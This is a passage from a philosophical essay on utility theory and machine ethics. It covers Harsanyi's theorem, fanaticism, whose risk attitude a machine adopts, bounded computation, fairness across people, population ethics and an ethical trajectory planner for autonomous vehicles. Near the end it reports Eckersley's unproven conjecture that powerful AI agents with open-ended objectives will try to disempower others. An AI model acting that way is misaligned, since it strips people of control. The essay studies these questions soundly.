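| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q between 0 and 1 | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles the matter |

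If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number u(x), such that

A ≿ B exactly when Σ p_A(x)u(x) ≥ Σ p_B(x)u(x),

where p_A(x) is the probability of x under gamble A. In other words, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives utilities from a person's choices among gambles, whereas Cloos picked the numbers for his household robot himself. To use their method for a fever of 104°F, we would set death at 0 and perfect health at 1, then ask a patient with the fever what risk of death she would accept from a cure. If she would accept a cure that kills one patient in a hundred, but nothing riskier, the fever has a utility of 0.99. That is +980 on Cloos's scale from −1000 to +1000, but he suggested −800 for the fever.

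The end points of 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If u represents her preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless on this scale, though one gap between outcomes can be twice as large as another.

Broome's warning that such numbers need not measure welfare applies here too, because the patient's 0.99 might reflect how mild she finds the fever or how much she dreads gambling with her life. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and derived the numbers, whereas a programmer usually starts with numbers, such as victims rescued, and derives the choices. Suppose a rescuer would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving three. She breaks no axiom, since a utility function with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(3) = 1.8 represents her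 preference. A program that maximises the expected number of people saved would take the gamble instead, and the theorem does not justify overruling her.

(In the original theorem the probabilities are objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. Later theorists derived them from the person's beliefs, which is closer to what a program has to work with.)

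### Harsanyi's step from one person to many

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's pleasures and pains, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, observes that he never tried to justify adding in particular. Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the four axioms.
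2. So does the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.)

It follows that one can choose a utility scale for each person so that the better prospect always has the higher sum of expected utilities.

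The reason is surprisingly simple. Suppose Ann might receive a benefit a and Bob a benefit b, and let W(a, b) be the overall utility when both do. Set W at 0 when neither receives anything. Now compare two lotteries on a single coin toss. In one, heads gives both of them their benefits and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ann her benefit and tails gives Bob his. Each of them has an even chance of a benefit either way, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good. Their expected utilities must then be equal:

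½W(a, b) + ½ × 0 = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

Doubling both sides gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). When only Ann's outcome varies, the overall ranking has to match hers, so W(a, 0) is her utility multiplied by some positive weight, and likewise for Bob. The overall utility is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

Someone who cares about equality will object to calling the two lotteries equally good, because doing so assumes from the start that it doesn't matter how outcomes are distributed between Ann and Bob. In one lottery they share the same fate, while in the other, one person is certain to be left with nothing.

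Sen accepted Harsanyi's theorem for the sake of argument but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, while Harsanyi added up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and his assumptions don't make the two proportional. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to how utility is measured. On Sen's view, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory only ranks outcomes from better to worse, but adding up welfare also requires the sizes of the differences between them.

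In the benefits office example from the first section, plan X left Ann at a welfare level of 9 and Bob at 2, and plan Y left both at 5. X has more total welfare, by 11 to 10. But suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. The utilities then add up to 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 for X and 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 for Y. An official who chooses Y is maximising a sum of utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but she is not a utilitarian, because Y has less total welfare.

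But she must then accept that, with the square-root function, an even chance of 9 or 2 is worse for a single person than 5 for certain, even though the average is 5.5. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off must also think that people should be cautious with their own welfare, and to the same degree. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard this link as the theorem's lasting importance. If such caution is a mistake, so that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected welfare, then utility is proportional to welfare (apart from the zero point) and Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion follows.

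Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory the word "welfare" had no exact quantitative meaning, so Sen had no independent quantity to compare with Harsanyi's utilities. She compares welfare to the size of a box. We can agree which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in a doorway, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume until we choose a measure. Harsanyi chose to measure welfare by gambles. One alternative is to ask how many years of mild pain would be as bad as one year of severe pain, but this assumes that welfare adds up over time.

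I think this is a good answer to anyone who defines welfare by preferences. It is less convincing against a hedonist, who believes that a pain has a definite strength whether or not anyone gambles on it. On her view, Harsanyi's utilities could fail to measure that strength. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) respond to Sen by adding further assumptions to the theorem, which suggests that they too found the original ones insufficient.

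Even if utility is welfare, the theorem allows any positive weights on people's welfare. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. Equal weights require an extra principle of impartiality and some way to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's.

### When two options cannot be ranked

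Both theorems assume completeness, which is hard to defend as a demand of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people hold that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but doesn't require her to make one about everything. Suppose Rosa can spend the summer at home near her friends or at her daughter's house by the sea, and can't say which is better. An extra £10 for staying at home doesn't help her decide. If the two summers had the same utility, the £10 would make her prefer staying at home, so assigning a single utility to each summer can't describe her preferences.

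Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, report a related objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who denies that a single number can always express an outcome's value. A free holiday in Hawaii is clearly better than an apple, but nobody can say by how much, and 1,001 apples need not be more tempting than 1,000. The example may show that completeness fails, because a large pile of apples and a holiday cannot be compared. It may instead show that continuity fails, because the holiday is better than any number of apples, even though everything can still be ranked. Kolker and colleagues build their program on the second reading, with classes of utility in which any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one.

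Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that if completeness fails and the other axioms hold, a person's preferences correspond to a set of utility functions instead of one, and the person prefers A to B when every function in the set gives A the higher expected utility. For Rosa, one function might give 4 to home and 6 to her daughter's house, and another might give 7 and 5, with £10 adding 0.1 to either option on both. A program using this set can rule out staying at home without the £10 when she could have it, but it cannot choose between home and her daughter's house.

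The program could ask Rosa or toss a coin, but tossing coins can leave her worse off. Suppose it has booked her a summer at home with the £10. It may swap this for the seaside, since neither is better, and later swap the seaside for home without the £10, since neither of those is better either. Rosa has then lost £10, although neither swap went against her preferences. The program can prevent this by remembering what it has already given up, but then its choices depend on the past as well as on the outcomes ahead.

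Most decision theorists accept Richard Jeffrey's compromise, which allows gaps in someone's preferences as long as they can be filled without breaking the other axioms. Rosa's gap passes this test, since either function would fill it. A designer who insists on a single score must pick one of the functions for her, and the program's output will look the same as if she had held that preference herself.

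### A one-in-a-billion chance

Consider a case in which every number is known. One option saves 1,000 lives for certain. Another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If utility is proportional to lives saved, the gamble has an expected utility of 10^−9 × 10^15 = 1,000,000, a thousand times that of the certain rescue. The calculator will therefore let the 1,000 people die to take a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody.

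Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, however large a sure benefit and however small the chance of winning a gamble, it prefers the gamble when the prize is big enough. Such a theory is open to exploitation. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which takes its name from a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that the promise is true, a promise worth 10^16 wallets has an expected return of ten wallets. If Pascal lowers the probability to one in 10^20, the mugger can offer the same expected return by promising 10^21 wallets.

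Pascal can answer many muggers by treating bigger promises as less believable. If his probability falls faster than the promised reward grows, the expected return shrinks as the mugger promises more. However, a few words can name a number of almost any size, so the probability has to fall extraordinarily fast, and it seems odd to be more certain that a claim is false merely because more would follow if it were true. This reply also doesn't help with the rescue, where the chance really is one in a billion.

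Another remedy is to put a ceiling on utility. For example, let the utility of saving n lives be n / (n + 1,000,000), which rises towards 1 and never reaches it. A simpler remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, as zero. Both reverse the verdict:

| Rule | Certain rescue | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bounded utility | 0.000999 | 0.000000001 |
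| Ignore chances below one in a million | 1,000 | 0 |

Bounded utility has awkward results when very many lives are at stake. Saving a billion lives for certain has a utility of 0.9990, while a 99.8 per cent chance of saving 10^15 has an expected utility of 0.9980. An agent maximising expected utility would therefore turn down a nearly certain chance to save a million times as many people.

It can also make the choice depend on people whom nobody can help or harm. Suppose the function applies to the total number of lives that go well, and ten trillion people in a distant galaxy already live well. The function is then almost flat, and saving 1,000 more people adds about 1 × 10^−17. The one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^15 more adds about 9.9 × 10^−17, so the function again favors the gamble. Whether the rescuers should save the thousand people in front of them would therefore depend on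 what they learned about that galaxy. A designer could avoid this by applying the function only to the lives at stake in the current choice. But then two missions that each save a billion people would together score almost 2, while one mission that saves two billion would score less than 1.

The threshold rule goes wrong when small risks repeat. Suppose a self-driving car can save two seconds by skipping a sensor check, but each skip has a one-in-two-million chance of killing somebody. The program treats the risk as zero and skips the check. Over a hundred million trips, the expected number of deaths is fifty. The rule also depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes, since she can divide almost any risk into possibilities that each fall below the threshold.

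In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory, whatever its formula or threshold, has to accept something unattractive. Suppose someone who can save 1,000 lives for certain is offered the chance to save ten times as many, but with 99 per cent of her current probability of success. The exchange looks excellent, and so does each further exchange on the same terms, but after 2,062 of them the probability has dropped below one in a billion. Anyone who accepts every exchange, and who thinks that "better than" is transitive, must conclude that the final gamble is better than the certain rescue. Anyone who refuses an exchange passes up ten times as many lives to avoid a slight drop in the probability of success. The only other option is to give up transitivity.

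Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that following expected utility, even when the probabilities are tiny, is the least bad choice. He objects that rejecting it can mean refusing good exchanges and letting a choice depend on remote events it doesn't affect, such as events in ancient India. He also argues that opponents must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. I find the point about remote events the hardest to answer. But his argument is about which gamble is better, and building a machine that takes such gambles may be a mistake even if he is right.

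A program would have trouble estimating such small probabilities. In the rescue case, the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever its chance of success exceeds one in a trillion, but a program could not work out from records of past rescues whether the chance was one in a billion or one in ten trillion. If it searches through thousands of speculative plans with enormous prizes, the plan with the highest expected utility will probably be one whose chance of success it has badly overestimated. The better it is at searching, the more such plans it will find.

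### Whose attitude to risk

Machines also have to make decisions about ordinary risks. In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will save one person for certain. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A program that maximises expected lives saved will choose the gamble, because it saves 1.5 lives on average instead of 1. It would still choose the gamble if the chance of saving three were 34 per cent, which gives an average of 1.02. Thoma thinks many people would save the one person for certain, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

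Someone who believes that all lives matter equally, including later ones, can still be cautious in this way because they dislike the prospect of saving nobody. Decision theorists such as Lara Buchak have developed alternatives to expected utility that allow for this attitude.

Thoma asks whose attitude the machine should adopt, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine might act as a proxy for the user, or for whoever would otherwise have made the particular decision, such as a local rescue coordinator. Or it might act for the designer or regulator, whose one decision determines what thousands of machines will do.

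If the machine acts on behalf of its user, it should sometimes be cautious. The manufacturer could provide a risk setting. If the user's attitude to risk is unknown, the machine could follow a principle that Buchak defends for choices made for others, and adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

A designer has reason to see things differently. Over a hundred independent cases like the one at the rescue centre, the cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under half a per cent. In her driving example, a car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian who may stumble into the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing the two people in a car behind. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people, but over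 100,000 such cases, staying kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Thoma argues that caution in each case is unreasonable from the designer's perspective, because it almost certainly leads to more deaths.

The strength of this argument depends on the odds. If the chance of saving three is only 34 per cent, the risky policy still has about a 46 per cent chance of doing worse than the cautious one over a hundred cases. It would take roughly 27,000 cases to bring that down to 1 per cent. The cases must also be independent, as Thoma stipulates, but cars running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same kind of fog. Even a designer who took the one-in-a-billion gamble a thousand times would have only about one chance in a million of saving anybody. So the best practical reason for maximising expected value, that it works out well in the long run, doesn't apply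 in the cases where the theory's recommendations are strangest.

Thoma sees problems with both answers. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for choices they would never have made. But designers do settle thousands of cases at once, and if they deferred to users they would have to ignore the predictable deaths. She also doubts that users and designers can simply share responsibility, since a policy that makes sense to one may be indefensible to the other. I think the user's claim is strongest when the risk is her own. In both of Thoma's examples, the people who may die are strangers, who have strong reason to prefer the policy with fewer deaths and little reason to care about the user's attitude to risk.

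### What the calculation costs

A real program has to work out the probabilities and outcomes that we have so far taken as given, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly with the number of moves it plans ahead. The robot that Winfield and colleagues built could simulate about thirty moves every half second, which was enough because it planned only one move at a time. Considering every sequence of three moves would have required 27,000 simulations, or seven and a half minutes. Five moves would have taken more than four and a half days, even without accounting for anything the humans might do in between. Kolker and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that someone supplies their program with the possible futures of each action.

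Planners can save a lot of work by reusing results when different sequences lead to the same state, as Cloos's design would, but then they have to keep track of the states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a household give over a million possible states, and each further fact doubles the number.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, try to describe what a program must give up when it has limited resources. They represent a moral situation as a network of affected parties, with a link wherever one party's condition directly influences another's. The breadth b of a program's model is the number of parties plus the number of links. Its depth H is the number of steps it looks ahead. They assume that the cost of a calculation is

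αb + βbH^p,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing everyone and the second is the cost of predicting what happens to them. With a fixed budget that is large compared with αb, the greatest affordable depth is proportional to b^(−1/p).

If everyone can influence everyone else, ten parties have 45 links and a breadth of 55, while a hundred parties have 4,950 links and a breadth of 5,050. With p = 1, a program that moves from ten parties to a hundred must cut how far it looks ahead by a factor of about 92. With p = 2, the factor is just under 10. Kanwal and colleagues chose the formula because it was tractable and did not measure any real system. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to search through alternative plans, which can grow exponentially. The general trade-off is still plausible, but its exact rate is an assumption.

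Their worked example shows what a short horizon can do. A social network has two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" who links the groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce a person's polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which fades slowly and spreads through the network. The scores penalise polarisation and disagreement, so the number closest to zero is best:

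| Depth | Sanction extremists | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At a depth of 2, the program sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. At a depth of 10, it also counts the resentment that spreads from the best-connected person in the network, so it leaves the connector alone. Looking further ahead doesn't help a program whose model is too coarse. If it lumps the connector together with the extremists, it has to treat all three alike, so it cannot consider the best option.

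Kanwal and colleagues treat the unlimited calculation as the truth that a limited program approximates. But Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, points out that the proper time horizon is disputed among both utilitarians and designers of reward-maximising programs. The "unlimited" row also contains a choice about this, which a faster computer would not help a designer make. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for every step into the future, so a harm 44 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of the same harm today. If the factor were 0.7 and everything else stayed the same, sanctioning the connector would score best however far ahead the program looked.

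## Who is affected: what a sum across people leaves out

Sen and Williams pointed out that a sum of people's welfare leaves out how evenly welfare is spread and which person ends up at which level. Perfect forecasts and measurements would not restore this information. A different formula can account for the spread, but the usual alternatives to a sum also ignore which person is at which level.

### A hundred small gains and one large loss

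A town has 101 residents, each at a welfare level of 100, and its traffic software must choose between two plans. Plan A sends every lorry down the lane where Marta lives. The other 100 residents each gain 1 from the quiet, and Marta loses 90. Plan B keeps the current lorry routes and adds a slightly quieter road surface, so everyone gains 0.09.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Final welfare | 100 people at 101, Marta at 10 | 101 people at 100.09 |
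| Total gain | +10 | +9.09 |
| Sum of square roots of final welfare | 1,008.1 | 1,010.5 |
| Level of the worst-off person | 10 | 100.09 |

A program that adds up welfare sends the lorries past Marta's house. Adding up the square roots of welfare instead reverses the decision, because an extra unit then counts for less the more someone already has. Raising each of the hundred neighbours from 100 to 101 adds about 5 to the score in total, while dropping Marta from 100 to 10 subtracts 6.84. This reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians need not value equality itself. Anyone who does must see some good in lowering the hundred neighbours to Marta's level, although nobody would gain from it.

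Utilitarians can reply that their theory already favours fairly equal incomes, since money does more for a poor person than for a rich one. People who object to plan A may be misreading the welfare figures as money and discounting the larger ones, when the figures already include that discount. This is a fair warning, but many people would still object after being reminded that the figures are welfare.

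Giving priority to the worse off means that others must gain more before the program sacrifices Marta, but it doesn't rule the sacrifice out. If plan A benefited 151 neighbours instead of 100, it would also have the higher sum of square roots. A program that ranked plans only by the welfare of the worst-off person would never choose plan A, but it would also reject a plan that raised a million people from 20 to 100 if it lowered someone at 10 by a hundredth of a unit.

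Square roots also require a meaningful zero point, which a sum over a fixed group of people does not. If the scale began 3,000 units lower, so that everyone started at 3,100, plan A would again score higher. The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem have an arbitrary zero, so they don't determine where it should be.

### Swapping the names

Suppose the lorries could go down Yusuf's lane instead of Marta's, with the same effect on welfare: a hundred people at 101 and one at 10. The total, the sum of square roots and the level of the worst-off person are all the same whichever lane the program picks. Each of these rules is anonymous, meaning that the score stays the same when two people trade places:

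F(…, Marta 10, …, Yusuf 101, …) = F(…, Marta 101, …, Yusuf 10, …)

Suppose Marta offered to take the lorries and Yusuf refused, or the council promised Yusuf five years ago that his lane would stay quiet, or Marta forged the survey that brought the lorries to town. Few people would think a coin toss appropriate in any of these cases, but an anonymous rule ignores this history, so it gives a program no reason to do anything else.

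The Andersons' article in Philosophy Now gives a more everyday example. Someone has promised to clean out her elderly parents' gutters today. As she is leaving, a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds her that she owes a favour. Her parents and her friend each have a claim on her because of their past dealings with her. If two strangers would benefit just as much from the same help, the sums would be the same, but neither stranger would have such a claim.

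A broken promise also upsets people and damages trust, and a sum of welfare includes those effects. To test whether the promise matters apart from them, we have to adjust the example until the welfare levels match again, for instance by making the lorries slightly quieter for Yusuf to offset his disappointment. Someone who still thinks the promise favours Yusuf is giving weight to the promise itself.

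A welfare score can account for past burdens if it measures welfare over whole lives. If lorries have used Yusuf's lane for the last ten years, his lifetime welfare is lower, so a prioritarian program will give extra weight to sparing him now. But it would give him the same weight if a bad back had lowered his welfare by the same amount, because the score doesn't record whether a loss came from injustice or bad luck.

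Anonymity is useful because it stops a program from favouring its designer's relatives or people of one race. But it also makes the program ignore who made a promise or gave consent, so a designer who wants these to count has to specify which facts about people may make a difference and exclude the rest.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls traced the utilitarian sum to a mistaken analogy between a person and a society. A person may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist in exchange for years without toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the burden and others get the benefit. If the 101 welfare changes in plan A were 101 days of Marta's life, she might well accept one dreadful day for a hundred slightly better ones. But the hundred gains go to her neighbours and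 do nothing to make up for her loss.

The utilitarian can deny that she relies on this analogy. She adds up people's welfare because everyone's matters equally. Harsanyi's theorem derives a sum from each individual's own prospects, without treating society as one person. If the residents didn't know whose lane the software would choose, and each had an equal chance of being the unlucky one, plan A would offer everyone an expected gain of 0.099, compared with 0.09 for plan B. Rawls thought people choosing the basic rules of their society under such ignorance would not gamble like this.

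She can also point out that taxes and quarantines impose losses on some people to benefit others, and that Rawls's own rule does the same when it favours the worst off over everyone else. The separateness of persons therefore cannot rule out every such trade-off. It is more plausible as a demand that whoever imposes a loss be able to justify it to the person who bears it. Marta may not accept a higher total, or a higher sum of square roots, as a justification for her loss.

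Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gets far more out of any resource than people lose by giving it up. Suppose each meal someone gives up lowers her welfare by 1 unit and raises the monster's by 100. A program that maximises total welfare will give the monster every meal. A program that maximises the sum of the square roots of each individual's welfare will still take a meal from someone whose welfare is 100, until the monster's own welfare reaches about a million.

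Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a utility monster's life, which would have to be millions of times better than ours. When we try, we probably picture a greedy human and react to that. Anyone who would swat a mosquito to spare a child an hour's itching already treats the child as a small utility monster, and doesn't feel bad about it. These points weaken the example as evidence against utilitarianism. But a program that relies on people's own reports has a similar problem even if no utility monster exists, because it would give the most to whoever exaggerated most. A capped scale like Jeremy's limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating.

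In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, with a crushed hand and painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

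Suppose that waiting would leave Jones's welfare at 10 instead of 100, and that the interruption would lower each viewer's welfare, also at 100, by a thousandth of a unit. Waiting then gives the higher total if there are more than 90,000 viewers. Summing the square roots of welfare, which gives priority to the worse off, raises the threshold to about 137,000, still far below the size of a World Cup audience. This priority helps Jones little because very small losses can still add up without limit.

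The utilitarian's best reply is that people already accept small risks of serious harm for small pleasures. They drive to a friend's house to watch a match, although a crash could leave them worse off than Jones. With 100 million viewers, each could reasonably prefer a one-in-100-million chance of being Jones to losing a quarter of an hour of the game. If everyone would have agreed beforehand to a policy of waiting, it is hard to see how the policy wrongs anyone. Scanlon's supporters can answer that Jones is already under the equipment, and the staff know it, so his risk is no longer tiny. Both positions seem reasonable to me, but they apply to different decisions. A broadcaster writing safety rules for all its stations is choosing among risks, while the staff in the building are choosing what to do to Jones.

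### When the number of people can change

In all these cases the same people exist whatever anyone does. Adding up welfare gives stranger results when a choice affects who will be born. Parfit showed in 1984 that if we rank populations by total welfare, then for any population of very happy people, some vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks higher. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

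One might hope for a formula that avoids it without creating some other problem. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems that say there isn't one, given some modest-looking conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates the simplest, which has four:

- Quality: there is some population of equally and very happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
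- Dominance addition: making everyone who exists better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low welfare levels, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

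To see the conflict, suppose that 1,000 people at a level of 100 meet the quality condition, and that a life at 3 or below is barely worth living. Compare four possible populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Happy thousand | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 |
| All at 2 | 100,000 at 2 | 200,000 |
| All at 3 | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 |

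Dominance addition implies that Mixed is no worse than Happy thousand, since the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Inequality aversion implies that All at 2 is at least as good as Mixed if there are enough newcomers, and 99,000 is enough for someone who ranks by total welfare. Egalitarian dominance implies that All at 3 is better than All at 2. Together, these rankings imply that All at 3 is better than Happy thousand, which contradicts the quality condition.

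Every theory therefore has to give something up. Ranking by total welfare violates quality and leads to the repugnant conclusion, while ranking by average welfare violates dominance addition, since the average falls from 100 to 2 when the newcomers arrive. Ranking by average welfare also makes it better to add one tortured person at −1,000 to the happy thousand than to add 99,000 people at 1, because the average is about 98.9 in the first case and 1.99 in the second.

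Hardly anyone rejects egalitarian dominance, but someone who sides with Jones against the football audience might reject inequality aversion, because they think 99,000 gains of one unit don't justify taking 99 units from each of a thousand people. However, Jones was the worst-off person in his example, and these thousand are the best off, so concern for the worse off now favours the many.

Arrhenius's better-known theorem, from 2000, shows that any complete ranking of populations must have at least one of six unwelcome implications. The repugnant conclusion is one, and preferring a few tortured people to many with positive welfare is another. As Eckersley summarises them, the other four are:

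- an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher total and average welfare;
- a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier;
- adding a group can make things worse even though adding a larger and worse-off group would make them better;
- no number of new, excellent lives can make up for one person's slipping from a life barely worth living to one slightly below that line.

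### Whether a powerful AI should have a utility function

Eckersley concludes from these theorems that high-stakes AI systems should not have utility functions in the strict sense. He lists systems whose choices affect who lives and how well: autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal justice, medical allocation and open-ended AI. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. People disagree about which condition to abandon, and he thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to make that choice for everyone. A function learned from human feedback has the same problem if it ranks every pair of outcomes.

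He proposes two replacements. A system could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could attach probabilities to comparisons, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Both have unavoidable drawbacks. A partial ranking must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would determine it. With probabilities, any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions in the example, so the chances of breaking each must add up to at least 1. This means at least one condition has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken.

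Eckersley concludes more than the theorem supports. He argues against complete rankings of populations, and the theorem shows that every such ranking has a drawback, whether a person or a machine uses it. It doesn't show that an incomplete ranking is better, because the system still has to do something when it faces options it hasn't ranked. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a better option, treating the options as equal, or doing more research, and admits that none of these is ideal.

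Choosing freely among unranked options can even lead to the result that the gaps in the ranking were supposed to prevent. Suppose a system choosing between plans for a future settlement accepts the quality condition and egalitarian dominance, and leaves Mixed unranked against both Happy thousand and All at 2. It may switch from Happy thousand to Mixed, since neither is better, and later from Mixed to All at 2 for the same reason. But it ranks All at 2 as worse than All at 3, which it ranks as no better than Happy thousand. Two permitted switches have left it with a plan that it ranks as worse than the one it started with, much as Rosa's program could lose her £10.

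Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either if the system uses them to maximise an expected score, because it then has a complete ranking again. Eckersley's better suggestion is that the system should act only when one option is ahead by some margin and otherwise ask for supervision. That seems sensible for a system with power over who will exist, mainly because people disagree and designers make mistakes, which would be true even without the theorems.

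The theorem also does not apply when the population is fixed, because its four conditions conflict only when comparing populations of different sizes. For a fixed population, adding the square roots of people's welfare violates none of them. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already appear in small decisions. He is right about a program that allocates fertility treatment, since its choices affect how many people are born. A program that schedules hip operations may face hard choices about fairness, but it does not face this contradiction.

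Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, agree that a function of outcomes alone is a safety risk, but they want to keep utility functions. Theirs would score a whole transition, from a starting state through an action to a result, as a particular person perceives it. They hold that the impossibility theorems do not apply to such functions. They are right about the form of the function, because moving from Mixed to All at 2 takes 99 units from each of a thousand people, and a score for transitions can count that loss against the move. But suppose that none of the four populations exists yet and one person scores four plans, one for each population, from the same starting point. If the plans differ only in their results, her scores give a complete ranking of the four populations, and the contradiction returns.

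Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and free of uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless others seriously threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and they don't follow from the theorems about populations.

### A vehicle that weighs fairness

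The people at risk on a road are the same whichever way a car steers, so a designer can try to combine several views of fairness without running into Arrhenius's theorems. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that does this. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress, and follows the one with the best overall score.

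A person's risk R is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person has a vehicle around them. The designers deliberately left out age and gender. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the final formula for the cost of risk to n road users:

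J = w_B × (ΣR_i / n) + w_E × D + w_M × (H_max)^γ − (w_B / n) × Σr_iR_i

The four terms represent the following:

- ΣR_i / n is the average risk, which the designers call the Bayes principle and regard as utilitarian.
- D is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- H_max is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, whatever its probability. The exponent γ scales it down.
- r_i is a person's responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1. Someone who runs a red light would get a higher value.

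The w's are weights. Geisslinger uses simple choices between two options for two people to show why he wants several principles. In one choice, the first option gives one person a 50 per cent chance of the worst possible harm, 1.0, and the other person no risk. The second gives each person a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. The average risk is 0.25 in the first option and 0.3 in the second, so the average alone favours putting all the risk on one person. The terms for equality and worst harm favour sharing it. But equality alone can favour certain, maximal harm to both people over a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury to one. Considering only the worst harm can favour a certain injury of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other over a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0 to each, even though the certain injuries have the higher average risk, 0.55 compared with 0.5.

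Only the responsibility term breaks anonymity. The first and last terms combine into w_B × Σ(1 − r_i)R_i / n, so the average discounts a responsible person's risk. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.2 and a driver 0.1, and another path reverses these risks. The average is 0.15 either way. If the driver ran a red light and has an r of 0.5, the averages become 0.125 and 0.1, which favours the second path, where the driver bears more risk. Because r stays below 1, raising one person's risk never lowers the average unless someone else's risk falls.

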